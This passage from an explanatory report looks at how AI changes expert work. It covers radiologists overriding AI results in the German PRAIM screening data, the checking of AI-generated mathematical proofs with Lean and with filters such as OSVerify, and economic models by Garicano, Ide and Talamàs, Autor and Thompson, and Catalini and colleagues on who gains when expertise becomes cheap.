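| Identifying birds in images | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Their explanation is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The health workers in Nigeria fit this pattern, since they knew less than the physicians and followed good and bad suggestions about equally often. If this is right, a reviewer who improves a mediocre tool's results may worsen them once the tool becomes better at the task than the reviewer.

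The losses were mainly in tasks where people chose among fixed options (g = −0.27), as a radiologist does when deciding whether to recall a woman. Tasks where people created something, such as text or an image, showed a small gain that could be due to chance. Results varied greatly between experiments, and most of the AI systems are now old. Showing the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

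Vaccaro and colleagues suggest giving the AI only the parts of a task that it clearly does better. Only three of the experiments divided the work this way in advance. Their average gain was g = 0.22, but the confidence interval (−0.42 to 0.87) includes zero, so the case for dividing work rests more on the failures of the alternative than on direct tests.

### How often German radiologists overrode the AI

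PRAIM shows how radiologists use AI results in routine work. It covered 461,818 women and 119 radiologists at 12 German sites from July 2021 to February 2023. Two radiologists still read every examination, and each could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The AI tagged 57% of examinations "normal", and the radiologist could see this tag before starting. For the 1.5% rated most suspicious by the AI, the viewer showed a warning only if the radiologist had first judged the images unsuspicious. The radiologist then had to accept or reject the warning.

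The radiologists who used the viewer saw 2,233 of these warnings and rejected 52%. The 1,077 they accepted led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. Like the Yale students who wrote their own notes first, the radiologists made their own judgment before seeing the AI's, so they couldn't simply adopt its view from the start. When Eisemann and colleagues published, nobody knew how many of the rejected warnings concerned real cancers, because finding out requires two to three years of follow-up.

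Overriding a "normal" tag was much rarer. In the AI group, 8,032 of the 154,891 examinations with that tag (5.2%) still went to a consensus conference. The AI also rated the control group's examinations, which allows a rough comparison.

| Examinations tagged "normal" | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Recalled | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
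| Cancers found per 10,000 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

The tag seems to have had little effect on how often radiologists referred a case, but they found fewer cancers among the tagged examinations in the AI group. At the control group's rate, they would have found about 36 instead of 20. Automation bias, chance or the way radiologists chose their cases could explain the difference. Some read the "normal" examinations in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest. Readers in the control group may also have seen the tag in their worklist. In the AI group, often only one of the two readers used the viewer, so the other may have made the referral. Even if the tag did cause radiologists to miss 16 cancers, the warnings led them to find 204.

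The radiologists' choice of cases also affects PRAIM's main result. Before adjustment, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.0. After adjustment for the AI's rating and for which radiologists read the images, the increase was 17.6%. An increase remained under several other methods, but MASAI's random assignment is more reliable.

Radiologists found far fewer cancers per hour among examinations tagged "normal" than among the rest. They spent an average of 39 seconds on a tagged examination and 67 seconds on any other. If both readers took that long, they spent about 170 hours on tagged examinations for each cancer they found there, compared with about 2.4 hours on the rest. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the reading workload would have been 57% lower and recalls 15% lower than with ordinary double reading.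 Detection would have been 16.7% higher, instead of 17.6%. That is close to the division of work Agarwal and colleagues recommend, but no person would have looked at the images of most women.

### Adoption and the demand for radiologists

Screening services have been more cautious than that. On 23 November 2026, England launched EDITH, a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). At least one radiologist will read every image at the 30 sites, and the National Health Service will change its procedures only if AI-supported reading proves as safe and effective as current practice, according to Xinhua's *英国启动大规模AI辅助乳腺癌筛查试验* (Zhang, 2026). Ireland's health service was still "exploring" the technology in October, The Irish Times reported in *AI being examined for use in State’s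 breast cancer screening* (2026). In Germany, PRAIM's 12 sites had already used AI within the national program, and Eisemann and colleagues called for screening guidelines to include it.

Health systems still want more radiologists, although in 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that "we should stop training radiologists now" because deep learning would surpass them within five years. Lund University, where MASAI's lead researchers work, says breast radiologists are in short supply. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes EDITH but warns that it won't remove the immediate need for more radiologists. The College represents the profession, so it has an interest in saying this.

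Rough arithmetic supports the College, however. About 2.1 million women a year attend breast screening in the UK, which at two readings each makes 4.2 million readings. At PRAIM's average of about 50 seconds per reading, a 44% reduction would save some 26,000 hours a year, equal to the full working time of about 16 people. Nobody can read mammograms all day, so the saving would be spread over more people, but reading screening images is evidently a small part of what radiologists do.

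Programs may also use the time saved to screen more women. Eisemann and colleagues note that guidelines now recommend screening from age 40 or 45 up to 74, whereas PRAIM covered women from 50 to 69. Extending a program from ages 50–69 to ages 45–74 would raise the number of readings by about half, if there were equally many women of each age. With MASAI's method, radiologists would then do only about 16% less reading than before, and they would have more suspicious findings to follow up.

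## Mathematics where software checks the proof

A computer can confirm a mathematical proof within hours or days, even if an AI model wrote it and it runs to hundreds of pages. By comparison, it can take two years to find out that a radiologist missed a cancer. AI models now solve problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) dates the tipping point to July 2025, when several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Fifteen months later, OpenAI released full or partial solutions to hundreds of open research problems.

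### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs in enough detail for a computer to check every step. Its core program, the kernel, accepts a proof only if each step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. An author can write "sorry" in place of a step, but Lean then gives a warning. Most authors build on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that human experts have checked.

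*Validating a Lean Proof*, in the Lean Language Reference, recommends stricter checks for proofs that might be misleading, including unreviewed AI-generated proofs. A person writes the statement to be proved in a separate, trusted file. A tool called Comparator then builds the submitted proof in isolation, reruns it through the kernel and confirms that it proves exactly that statement. Lean itself could still have a bug, such as one discovered in 2026, or the trusted file could state the wrong theorem.

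Only someone who knows what the theorem was meant to claim can rule out that last risk. In *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor therefore urge mathematicians to learn to read Lean, which takes much less time than learning to write it. They trained their colleagues with a game in which an AI model translated a theorem twice, once with a subtle error, and the players had to find the error.

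### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Problem 728 on the website that collects the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems shows how this can go wrong. It concerns whole numbers a, b and n for which a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. As stated on the website, the problem was to find examples in which a and b are both larger than some small fraction of n, and a + b exceeds n by more than a given multiple of log n.

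That question can be answered in one line. Let a and b both equal n. Then both products are n! × n!, and a + b exceeds n by n, which is more than any fixed multiple of log n once n is large. With n = 10, the claim is only that 10! × 10! divides itself. Lean would accept this correct proof. But *Formal Conjectures* (2026) explains that the interesting question is whether a + b can exceed n by an amount close to log n, and that the wording had left out the upper limit. Because the mistake was in the English, comparing the Lean code with its source would not have revealed it.

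People had to work out what Erdős meant. According to *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026), an early AI solution settled one version of the problem, but it wasn't clear that he had meant that version. Members of the website's forum then identified the intended version, which Kevin Barreto gave to GPT-5.2 Pro on 5 January 2026. Aristotle, a theorem-proving tool made by Harmonic, produced a Lean proof the next day.

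A statement that is accidentally false is less dangerous, because the software won't accept any proof of it. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the Xena blog. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line of Lean, but Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so a careless version is false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. An expert would spot this immediately, but other statements take far more reading. The company Axiom has formalized the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof fills tens of thousands of pages, and its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the hardest of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence for the statement is that Axiom's system managed to prove it.

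### Three routes to acceptance in 2026

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that the number grows barely faster than n. OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that OpenAI approached them privately and that they wrote up their views without its direct involvement. They saw an edited version of the model's reasoning but not its original output. This limits what they could learn about how the model found the proof, but it matters little for whether the proof is right, since a proof can be checked without knowing how it was found. Anyone who can't follow the argument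 has to trust these experts, as with most proofs by people.

The Jacobian conjecture needed no such trust. It concerns polynomial maps, which turn a list of numbers into another list using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. The conjecture was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first. For example, the map from (x, y) to (x, y + x²) has determinant 1, and the map from (x, y) to (x, y − x²) undoes it.

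On 20 July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a three-variable counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the company's model Fable (Monash Lens, *hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx*). To check it, one computes the determinant of nine derivatives, confirms that it is constant, and shows that the map sends two different points to the same place, so it has no inverse. Quantum Calculus' *Jacobian conjecture solution* verifies the counterexample with a short piece of computer algebra. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, that the example is extremely quick to verify but very unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Checks in the proof language Lean appeared the same day, as did one in Isabelle, another proof language, by Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal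 Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*.

OpenAI's December result has a much longer proof. An exotic four-dimensional sphere is a space that can be continuously, but not smoothly, transformed into the ordinary four-dimensional sphere. OpenAI's six papers on such spheres, dated 4 December, total about 465 pages, according to Yang's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想* (2026). The main result, that at least one exotic sphere exists, is proved in Lean. By the end of the next day, a public build report showed that Lean had accepted the proof with only the standard axioms and no skipped steps, according to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026).

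Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (2026) covers the checking that software leaves to people. The auditors read the formal statement and found that it negates a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib. They also scanned 1,931 files, about 328,000 lines, and found no skipped steps or added axioms, though they had not yet rerun the proof. The statement is short, so people can learn what the theorem says without reading all those lines, but they still need some topology to understand it. For example, the version the auditors transcribe doesn't require the space to be compact, and a reader has to know that a four-dimensional space of this kind with the sphere's basic shape is always compact to see that the omission isn't a loophole.

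The Lean proof doesn't cover everything in the papers. It uses equations from physics to rule out a smooth match for one space, while the lead paper relies on a theory that Kim Morrison helped to develop. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) noted that the lead paper's argument had no Lean proof yet, and started a project to write one. The formal theorem also doesn't cover the papers' claim that there are infinitely many exotic spheres, so specialists have to examine that claim in the usual way.

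Translating a proof into Lean used to take far longer than reading it. By October, Armstrong (2026) had used AI to formalize one of his own papers, 145 pages long, in about 36 hours, according to *Autoformalization is now very easy*. OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids took a further 17 hours to formalize and verify, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reports that Anthropic's agents needed 11 days to formalize Fermat's Last Theorem in early September but only 30 hours by November. If Lijo's model is correct and fewer errors escape when checking is easier, published mathematics should become more reliable. Axiom's work on finite simple groups supports this, since the company says it found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers.

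Few results can be checked as easily as the Jacobian example. These three results are all counterexamples, but two needed long proofs to show that the example works.

### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Even at one week per paper, one specialist would need about 15 working years to check them all. Many specialists would share the work, but few people are qualified to judge any one paper.

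Some of the papers also depend on each other. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes a 62-page proof that no algorithm can decide, for every equation of a certain kind, whether it has a solution in fractions. The proof relies on two other new results from the same release, so a reviewer has to check those too. Within four days, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider repairs normal for research at this level.

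Lean took over some of the checking, but less than the number of theorems with Lean code suggests. Buzzard counts 290 such theorems, and for about 38 of them the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers settles a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean file proves only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem. For the papers without Lean, it warns in its notes that "some of the unformalized results could have issues", as quoted in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) on Lance Fortnow's site.

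In September, the mathematician Henry Cohn warned that releasing AI solutions without verifying them could push a lot of work onto other researchers. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) likewise calls verification "the expensive step", because AI can write papers much faster than people can referee them.

### Filtering candidate proofs

When no Lean proof exists, software can still discard some invalid proofs before an expert sees them. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) presents OSVerify, a tool designed to reject as many invalid proofs as possible while rejecting no more than a small share, such as 5%, of the valid ones. Valid solutions to hard problems are rare, so rejecting one may mean missing a discovery.

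OSVerify splits a proof into parts and then splits those again. An AI model looks for possible errors in the whole proof and in each part. A second stage checks each suspected error separately, usually 16 times, to judge whether it is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. OSVerify rejects the proof if it confirms even one serious error. Nie and colleagues reason that judging a specific objection is easier than searching a whole proof for mistakes.

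OSVerify left experts with 46% fewer invalid proofs to review, on average, than asking a model repeatedly whether the whole proof is valid and counting the votes, when both methods had the same limit on wrongly rejecting valid proofs. With extra training of OSVerify's second stage, the reduction was 57%. The benefit was smaller on research-level problems, where OSVerify without the extra training, using the model gpt-oss-120b, caught 58% of invalid proofs and voting caught 36%.

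The saving for experts depends on how rare valid proofs are. In a Google DeepMind project on Erdős problems, only 6.5% of 200 graded AI solutions were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). The following illustration combines that share with the research-level catch rates and assumes that each filter loses 5% of the valid proofs.

| Filter | Invalid proofs caught | Proofs an expert reads per valid one found |
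|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 15.4 |
| Voting | 35.9% | 10.7 |
| OSVerify | 58.0% | 7.4 |
| OSVerify with extra training | 62.3% | 6.7 |

An expert would therefore read about half as many proofs, but most of them would still be wrong. The software would have missed the errors in these proofs, so each might take longer to judge. Nie and colleagues chose the rejection thresholds using the same proofs they tested, which probably makes the results look somewhat better than they would on new problems. They also used weak models to imitate problems beyond a model's ability, and stronger models may do better.

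With stronger models, OSVerify found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI papers it checked, and human experts confirmed that the mistakes were real. The main conclusions still held after the mistakes were corrected. However, a flawed proof of a true theorem is a problem for a reader who wants to reuse one of its steps.

### The work left to mathematicians

People who build tests of AI mathematics already divide the work in the way Lean encourages. *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) describes 341 tasks in which mathematicians wrote and audited the formal statements and left the proofs to AI. For *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI also wrote some of the statements, and one of the researchers checked that they matched the original problems. If AI takes over more of the work on formal statements, mathematicians may be left mainly with explaining results, choosing problems and judging what is important.

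A machine-checked proof still needs explaining, because it can puzzle even the people who produced it. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) describes a gap noticed in a ChatGPT draft after the Lean proof based on it was already complete. Translating the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics revealed that Aristotle had repaired the gap without anyone noticing. The Jacobian counterexample is easy to check but hard to understand. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, accounts for which terms appear in it, but not for their coefficients. Still, a model that can write a research paper may soon explain one well, and OpenAI has promised clearer papers in future releases.

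A company that can afford to have AI try every open problem on a list has less need for people to choose among them. OpenAI's model attempted about 4,000 open problems and solved 372. People still sometimes help choose the problem, and Alpöge credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question that led to the Jacobian result. People are harder to replace when the work requires new questions and theories. The lead paper on exotic spheres used a theory that Morrison and two colleagues had already built.

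Predictions about what AI can't do have quickly become outdated. In February 2026, the mathematician Martin Hairer called mathematics "quite 'safe'" because he had seen no AI model produce a genuinely new idea. Fortnow agreed on the blog Computational Complexity (2026), but warned that this could change fast. People may remain responsible for judging importance for longer, since in November the models in Epoch's tests still struggled to pick out the key findings of their own research. Importance also depends partly on what mathematicians care about, which no proof can settle. But AI already has some role in judging it, because Leech and colleagues measured the October release partly against a list of the top 500 open problems that AI models had ranked.

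## Economic models of who gains when expertise becomes cheap

When AI takes over part of an expert's work, as it has in mathematics, people's pay could rise or fall, because cheap expertise helps those who lacked it but also competes with the experts who sold it. Three economic models predict different outcomes, largely because they differ on what stays scarce: experts' time, the training a job demands, or people's capacity to check a machine's work.

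### Garicano's firms

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano proposed a model of why firms have layers. Each worker faces one problem per period and doesn't know in advance how hard it will be. A person's knowledge is the share of problems they can solve, and each solved problem is worth 1. A worker who gets stuck can ask a more knowledgeable colleague, the solver. Each question takes some of the solver's time, even if the solver can't answer it.

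Suppose a question takes half a period, the workers can solve half of their problems, and the solver can solve 90%. Four workers bring about two questions per period, which fills the solver's time. The team solves 90% of its four problems, or 3.6 on average, whereas the same five people working separately would solve 2.9. In general, if a question takes a share h of a period and the workers' knowledge is z, one solver can support

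n = 1/(h × (1 − z))

workers. Workers who could solve 75% of their problems would ask half as many questions, so one solver could support eight of them. The best solvers gain the most from large teams, so the market matches them with the most knowledgeable workers.

Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, add AI to these firms. They assume that all AI agents have the same knowledge and that there is more computing power than people can use. In one version of the model, AI can only answer questions. In the other, it can also take on problems itself, as a human worker would.

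The following figures come from the paper's formulas and assume that a question takes half a period. People's knowledge is spread evenly from 0 (able to solve no problems alone) to 1 (able to solve all of them). The AI can solve 85% of problems, so it knows more than 85% of people.

| | Pay of the least knowledgeable | Pay of the most knowledgeable | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.36 | 1.58 | 0.69 |
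| AI that only advises | 0.85 | 1.24 | 0.87 |
| AI that also does the work | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.71 |

### Why advice helps novices and AI workers help experts

When AI can only give advice, there is more of it than people need, so competition drives its price to zero. A person with no knowledge can take every problem to the AI, solve 85% of them, and keep all the proceeds. The best human solvers earn less than they did without AI because about 73% of people now take their questions to the AI instead.

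If the AI can also work by itself, advice is no longer free. An agent working alone produces 0.85 per period, so nobody will rent one out for less. The person with no knowledge asks about every problem, uses half an agent's time, and pays 0.425 for it, which is half of what the two produce together. The most knowledgeable person can now hire about 13 agents as workers and solve the 15% of problems they can't. The team produces 13.3, the agents cost 11.3, and the expert keeps 2.

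People in the middle earn less under this version. Someone who knows exactly as much as the AI earned 1.00 before and now earns 0.85, the price of renting an AI agent that does the same work.

With a weaker AI, the least knowledgeable can lose too. If the AI solves only 42.5% of problems and can only advise, they earn 0.43, up from 0.36 without AI. If it can also do the work itself, they earn 0.27, because the best solvers supervise AI agents and novices have to ask less knowledgeable people for help. IESE Insight's *How to understand AI's potential impact on knowledge jobs* illustrates this kind of AI with a law firm. A system as good as an average associate increases the supply of associates and lowers their pay, but it also creates demand for partners, so the best associates move up.

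Total output is always higher when AI can work, because computing power that would otherwise sit idle produces something. Ide and Talamàs therefore see a trade-off for regulators, since limiting autonomy reduces inequality but also lowers output. In the table, people's average pay is barely higher with AI that can work than with no AI, and most of the additional output goes to whoever owns the computing power. A government that could tax those owners and share the proceeds might not need to limit autonomy to help novices.

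For most systems, the EU's Article 14 only requires that a person can intervene, so it doesn't impose such a limit. A rule that a person must request and accept every result would come closer to the advice-only case. Most real tools fall between the two versions. For example, an AI legal assistant can review documents by itself but can't argue in court.

The model also assumes there are always more problems than people and machines can take on, which rules out unemployment. In an extension where computing power outgrows the supply of problems, everyone who knows less than an autonomous AI loses their job.

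### When the AI can be wrong

Ide and Talamàs leave the work of checking out of their model. Their AI sometimes fails to solve a problem, but it never gives a wrong answer that looks right, so the person asking has nothing to verify. This matters most for the result that novices gain from advice. Suppose the AI instead gives a convincing wrong answer to each of the 15% of problems it can't solve, and the novice can't tell. If each wrong answer cancels out the value of 3.3 solved problems, the novice's net output falls to about 0.36, no more than the novice earned without AI. The health workers in Nigeria had a similar problem, since they followed helpful and harmful suggestions about equally often.

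In *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) model the same kind of firm, but with an AI that can make mistakes. In one case, AI does the easiest tasks, and junior workers check everything it produces and redo what is wrong. Juniors can check only work they could have done themselves, so the firm must hire juniors who know at least as much as the AI.

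In one of the paper's numerical settings, the firm hires juniors who can solve 65% of its problems before AI arrives. AI then takes over the easiest half of the tasks and gets 10% of them wrong. Checking a task takes half as long as doing it, and redoing one takes 80% as long. By the paper's formulas, the firm now needs 21% less junior time but hires juniors who can solve 82% of problems. It also needs only about half as much time from senior experts, because these juniors ask fewer questions.

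The firm hires juniors who know more partly because it pays for their knowledge over fewer hours, while each question they can answer themselves still saves the same amount of senior time. A more reliable AI therefore leads the firm to hire juniors who know even more. If the AI were wrong half the time, the firm would hire juniors who could solve only 68% of problems.

By contrast, firms lower their entry requirements when AI extends what a junior can do instead of doing the task for them. Xu and colleagues conclude that a fall in junior hiring isn't inevitable and would reflect how firms choose to use AI. But their model overstates how reliable checking is, because juniors in it who meet the knowledge requirement catch every error. Many of the consultants who used GPT-4 accepted the wrong answer to their business case even though they had the knowledge to solve it.

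### Which tasks the machine takes

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson ask whether automation removes the hard or easy parts of existing jobs. They use "expertise" to mean the ability to do tasks that most workers can't do without training. Expertise earns a wage premium and keeps people who lack it out of the occupation.

Their model's two main assumptions are that a more expert worker can do everything a less expert one can, and that a worker in an occupation must be able to do every task in it that a machine doesn't do. If a machine takes over the hardest tasks, less-trained people can enter the occupation, which raises employment and lowers pay. If it takes over the easy tasks, workers spend their time on the hard ones and their pay rises, but fewer people qualify.

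For example, computers took over much of the routine work of both accounting clerks and inventory clerks. Accounting clerks no longer had to record every transaction or reconcile bank statements by hand, which left them with problems and decisions that required specialized knowledge. Inventory clerks no longer had to compute prices or compile stock records, which left them with counting, stocking and weighing.

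| | Employed in 1980 | Employed in 2018 | Hourly pay in 1980 | Hourly pay in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while their number fell by 31%. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% while their number almost tripled. A forecast based only on how much of each job a computer could do would have predicted similar outcomes for both.

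In the model, pay in an occupation can rise as machines take over its easier tasks one by one, then drop suddenly when they take over the hardest task and anyone can do what is left. A few years of rising pay are therefore not evidence that workers are safe from a later drop.

Autor and Thompson tested the idea on 303 US occupations by comparing official task descriptions from 1977 and 2018. Pay fell and employment rose, relative to other occupations, in those that lost expert tasks. The reverse happened in occupations that lost inexpert tasks. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which rose in occupations that gained tasks.

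They measured expertise by how rare and specialized the words in a task description are. With this method nobody has to judge each task, but some of the results are odd. "Devises procedures for physical testing of materials", a task for physicists, scores as less expert than the average task because all the words are common, while "mop" counts as a specialist's word. They corrected some of these errors with a list of 3,000 words that most fourth graders know.

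The number of accounting clerks may also have fallen because computers made each clerk much more productive, so employers needed fewer of them to do all the accounting they wanted. Autor and Thompson acknowledge this possibility but exclude it from their model by assuming that demand for an occupation's output grows strongly when the output gets cheaper. That assumption may hold for software but not for tax returns, which people need only once a year.

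### A job that consists of checking

The data end in 2018, before language models, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose a job consists of filing, drafting and checking, and AI takes over the drafting. On a scale of expertise from 0 to 10, filing rates 1 and drafting rates 6.

If checking rates 8, the job's hardest task remains, so nobody new can enter. The trained workers can handle more drafts each, and their pay should hold or rise. If checking rates 2, the rating of the hardest remaining task drops from 6 to 2. Many more people can then do the job, and the pay premium for knowing how to draft disappears. The specialist therefore gains or loses depending on whether checking takes as much expertise as doing the work.

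Court filings and mathematics need both kinds of checking. Looking up a citation or running a proof through Lean is easy, but only an expert can judge whether the cited decision supports the argument or the proved theorem is the intended one. The easy check does little to lower the barrier to a job that still includes the hard one. However, an employer might split the two and give the lookup to a paralegal. Autor and Thompson's model doesn't allow for this because it takes each bundle of tasks as given.

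Their measure can mislead when applied to AI, because entry in the model depends on the hardest task in the job, while the data use the average across tasks. In the example where checking is rated 8, removing the drafting lowers the average from 5 to 4.5, so the measure would predict falling pay even though the barrier to entry hasn't changed.

A single scale of expertise may not capture how well people check work. Huang and colleagues treat doing a task and checking it as separate abilities, and in their model only the first affects a worker's value without AI. With AI, some workers who previously fell short of the employer's standard meet it because they verify well, while others no longer meet it because they delegate and verify badly. If the two abilities are only loosely related in practice, AI will change who counts as a good specialist as well as how much specialists earn.

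A license can also keep pay high when checking is easy. If the law requires a physician to sign the note, an assistant who could check it just as well still can't replace the physician.

### The measurability gap

In Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, checking is the scarce resource for the whole economy. They argue that the cost of doing a task with AI falls as computing power grows, whereas the cost of verifying the result depends on people, whose time and experience grow slowly if at all. Their two cost curves are, in slightly simplified notation,

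cost to automate = complexity of the task / (computing power × knowledge)

cost to verify = expert's wage × feedback time / expert's experience

Knowledge includes public knowledge and a company's own data. Feedback time is how long it takes to find out whether a result is right, from milliseconds for a program that won't compile to years for an investment.

Suppose a task costs 120 to automate, and a person would charge 100 to do it. Doubling the computing power cuts the cost of automation to 60, so a company hands the task to AI. If the feedback time is 12 and the expert's experience is 10, verification costs 120 (100 × 12/10) with or without the extra computing power. If the company is willing to pay at most 80 for verification, it will use the AI's output unverified.

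| | Affordable to verify | Too expensive to verify |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to automate | "Safe Industrial Zone" | "Runaway Risk Zone" |
| Expensive to automate | "Human Artisan Zone" | "Pure Tacit Zone" |

The measurability gap is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to verify. As Catalini and colleagues recognize, it is an imperfect guide to the danger because the two shares may cover different tasks. If 60% of tasks are cheap to automate and 50% are affordable to verify, the gap is 10 points. But if only 30% are both, AI will do another 30% of all tasks without affordable verification.

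In this model, workers gain if they can verify AI's output and take responsibility for it, or if their work is hard to measure. Pay for tasks with measurable results falls toward the cost of computing, however much training the tasks used to require. Companies that can insure their customers against an AI's mistakes also gain.

The claim that verification limits growth depends on the model's assumption that only verified AI work adds to production. Suppose AI agents do 100 units of work, people can verify 70, and 10% of the agents' work departs from what people intended. Of the 30 unverified units, the model counts 3 as waste that uses up resources. The other 27 add nothing to production, even though they may be perfectly good. In Lijo's model, by contrast, leaving work unchecked is efficient when errors are rare enough.

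Feedback time is also a questionable measure of the cost of checking. A radiologist can read a mammogram in about a minute, long before anyone knows whether the reading was right. Catalini and colleagues defend their measure by saying that the expert remains responsible until the truth comes out. That responsibility is a real cost, but it is closer to an insurance premium than to the cost of doing a check. Lijo's formula makes checking more worthwhile when an error stays hidden longer and does more harm, whereas in Catalini and colleagues' model the same delay makes people give up on checking.

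### How verification could lose its training ground

People learn to judge work partly by doing it. Catalini and colleagues argue that automating junior work therefore reduces the supply of future checkers, which they call the "Missing Junior Loop". In the simplest version of their model, experience grows with the time people spend on routine work or deliberate practice, and a fixed share of it fades each year. In the long run,

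experience = (time on routine work + time on practice) / rate of fading

If people spend 40% of their time on routine work and a tenth of their experience fades each year, their experience settles at 4. If AI cuts that work to 10% of their time, experience falls to 1 and verification costs four times as much. To prevent this, people would have to spend another 30% of their time practicing, for example on simulated cases, and somebody would have to pay for it. Trainees' routine work used to cover part of that cost.

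Experts may speed up the automation of their own work. When a senior programmer corrects an agent's code, the correction can become training data that helps the next model do the work without the programmer. Catalini and colleagues call this the "Codifier's Curse". An expert who refuses to help gains little if competitors keep supplying the same data.

In *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025), Enrique Ide, one of the two economists behind the advice-or-work model, finds a related danger that can arise even if juniors keep their jobs. Novices in the paper's model learn skills that are hard to write down by working alongside experts. Automating entry-level work raises output immediately, but it can slow growth and leave people worse off if it moves novices away from the most productive experts, because the best practices then spread more slowly. A technology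 that lets more novices learn from those experts has the opposite effect. For a law firm that adopts AI, whether associates still work with its best partners may therefore matter more than how many associates it hires.

The argument about juniors in Catalini's model is helped by its assumption that time spent checking AI's work adds nothing to experience, so that someone who reviews drafts all day learns no more than someone who does nothing. Penda's clinical officers seem to have learned from their alerts, which suggests otherwise. But they were still treating patients and writing plans themselves, so their case doesn't show what someone who has only ever reviewed would learn.

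The model also holds wages and companies' budgets for checking fixed. If verifiers became scarce, their pay should rise and more people should want to train. A full account of the shortage would have to include this response, though it might not be enough, because a company that trains a good verifier can lose that person to a competitor.

### The objection that AI also makes checking cheaper

AI can also check work. In an extension of the model, the company uses a human or a machine check, whichever is cheaper, and machine checks get cheaper as computing power grows. On its own, this would remove the asymmetry that the whole argument depends on. Catalini and colleagues reply that an AI checker tends to miss the same errors as the AI that did the work. Companies would then believe they had verified more when they had let more errors through.

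They assume a large penalty for such shared errors but don't estimate it, and the evidence differs between fields. In mathematics, AI has made checking far cheaper, and Lean's kernel doesn't tend to miss the same errors as a language model. In Demir's legal test, requiring a second model to agree halved the rate of wrong answers, but the models still shared many errors. AI judges of clinical notes could barely detect missing facts. Cheap computing helps much less there, because repeating a check that can't detect a kind of error won't find more of those errors.

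Catalini and colleagues accept that some results, such as mathematical proofs and protein structures, are much easier to check than to produce. But they classify any check with a measurable result, such as whether a program passes its tests, as execution rather than verification. Under that definition, progress in checking can never make verification abundant, because any check that a machine learns to do no longer counts as verification. How much verification remains matters in practice, but the paper has no data on this.

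### Where the models disagree and what data would help

The models differ on whether more AI autonomy makes an economy richer. In Ide and Talamàs's model it always does, because an agent that works adds output. In Catalini's model it may not, because agents can use up resources on work that only looks right. Audits of AI output that companies used without checking would help decide between the models. If nearly all of that work were sound, Catalini's model would understate the economy's output by excluding it. If much of it were faulty, Ide and Talamàs's model would overstate the gain from autonomy.

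They also disagree about novices. Ide and Talamàs expect the least knowledgeable people to gain the most when AI only advises. Autor and Thompson expect newcomers to gain and people already in the job to lose if AI removes the expert tasks that kept newcomers out. Catalini and colleagues expect novices to lose the work that would have trained them. A fall in junior hiring wouldn't show who is right, since it could mean that AI agents compete with juniors, that the tasks left to people now need more training, or that companies have stopped training people they will need later.

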